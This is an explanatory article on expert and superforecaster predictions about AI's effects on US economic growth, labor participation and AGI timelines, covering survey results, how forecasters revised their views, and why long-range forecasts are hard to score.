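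The economists nonetheless expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, slightly faster than official forecasts of around 2%. If AI reached the rapid level, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was still just 3.5%. In that case they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for half of the drop, or around 10 million jobs. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) opened with economists predicting "significant job losses, as AI takes off", although they had given the rapid level only a 14% chance. In their main forecast, participation still fell to 58%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), compared with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62% for 2050.

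Several economists explained why better AI might not bring much faster growth. They cited the slow gains from earlier technologies, the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, and an aging population. Work that AI can't do also limits total output. Suppose the economy needs two halves of its work in fixed proportions, and AI makes people ten times as productive in one half but changes nothing in the other. Output then rises by 82%. This adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 25 years, and about 6 if it takes ten. Economists who agree about what the technology can do can therefore make very different growth forecasts if they disagree about how long the change will take.

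Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variance in economists' forecasts was between the scenarios for AI progress. So nearly all of their disagreement would remain even if everyone knew how good AI was going to be. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

Kokotajlo thinks economists make a basic mistake when they rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He told Collier that growth has sped up over history, and that rabbits and grass show how quickly physical things can multiply. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that no industrial revolution was coming would have been right.

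### Who changed their minds

Some economists have publicly revised their views because of their own data. Bryan Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities after seeing how it performed on his exam, though much less about its effect on the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported a larger employment gap among young workers than in 2025, but became more cautious about attributing it to AI.

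Superforecasters as a group seem to have learned from their mistakes. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they gave an earlier median date for AGI and expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner. The two studies had different participants, so this doesn't prove that the people who were wrong changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides better evidence because the same people answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. About three-quarters of the participants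 stayed within one level of their first answer. The panel had not been asked about AGI in this form before, so it is not known how far its expected date for AGI has moved.

Forecasters may still be revising their predictions too slowly. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed. If that figure doubled every four months, it would reach almost 12 hours by the end of December.

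Well-known forecasters have switched more than once between moving their AGI forecasts earlier and moving them later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of them and finds that only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. A group can reasonably move the same way if its members are all reacting to the same news, such as the improvement in coding agents that winter, even though a forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision.

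### From near dates to distant ones

There is little evidence so far that people who predicted recent AI benchmark results correctly are more reliable about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

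These comparisons show only that good and bad short-range forecasters hold similar views about the distant future. They can't show which views are right, because the distant dates have not arrived. The forecasts that can be scored today are also a biased sample. A forecast that AI will do something in 2050 is proved wrong if AI does it sooner, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but a forecast that AI will do something by 2050 can't be proved wrong until then, however unrealistic it is. The errors known so far among long-range forecasts are therefore mostly those of people who expected too little.

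The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.
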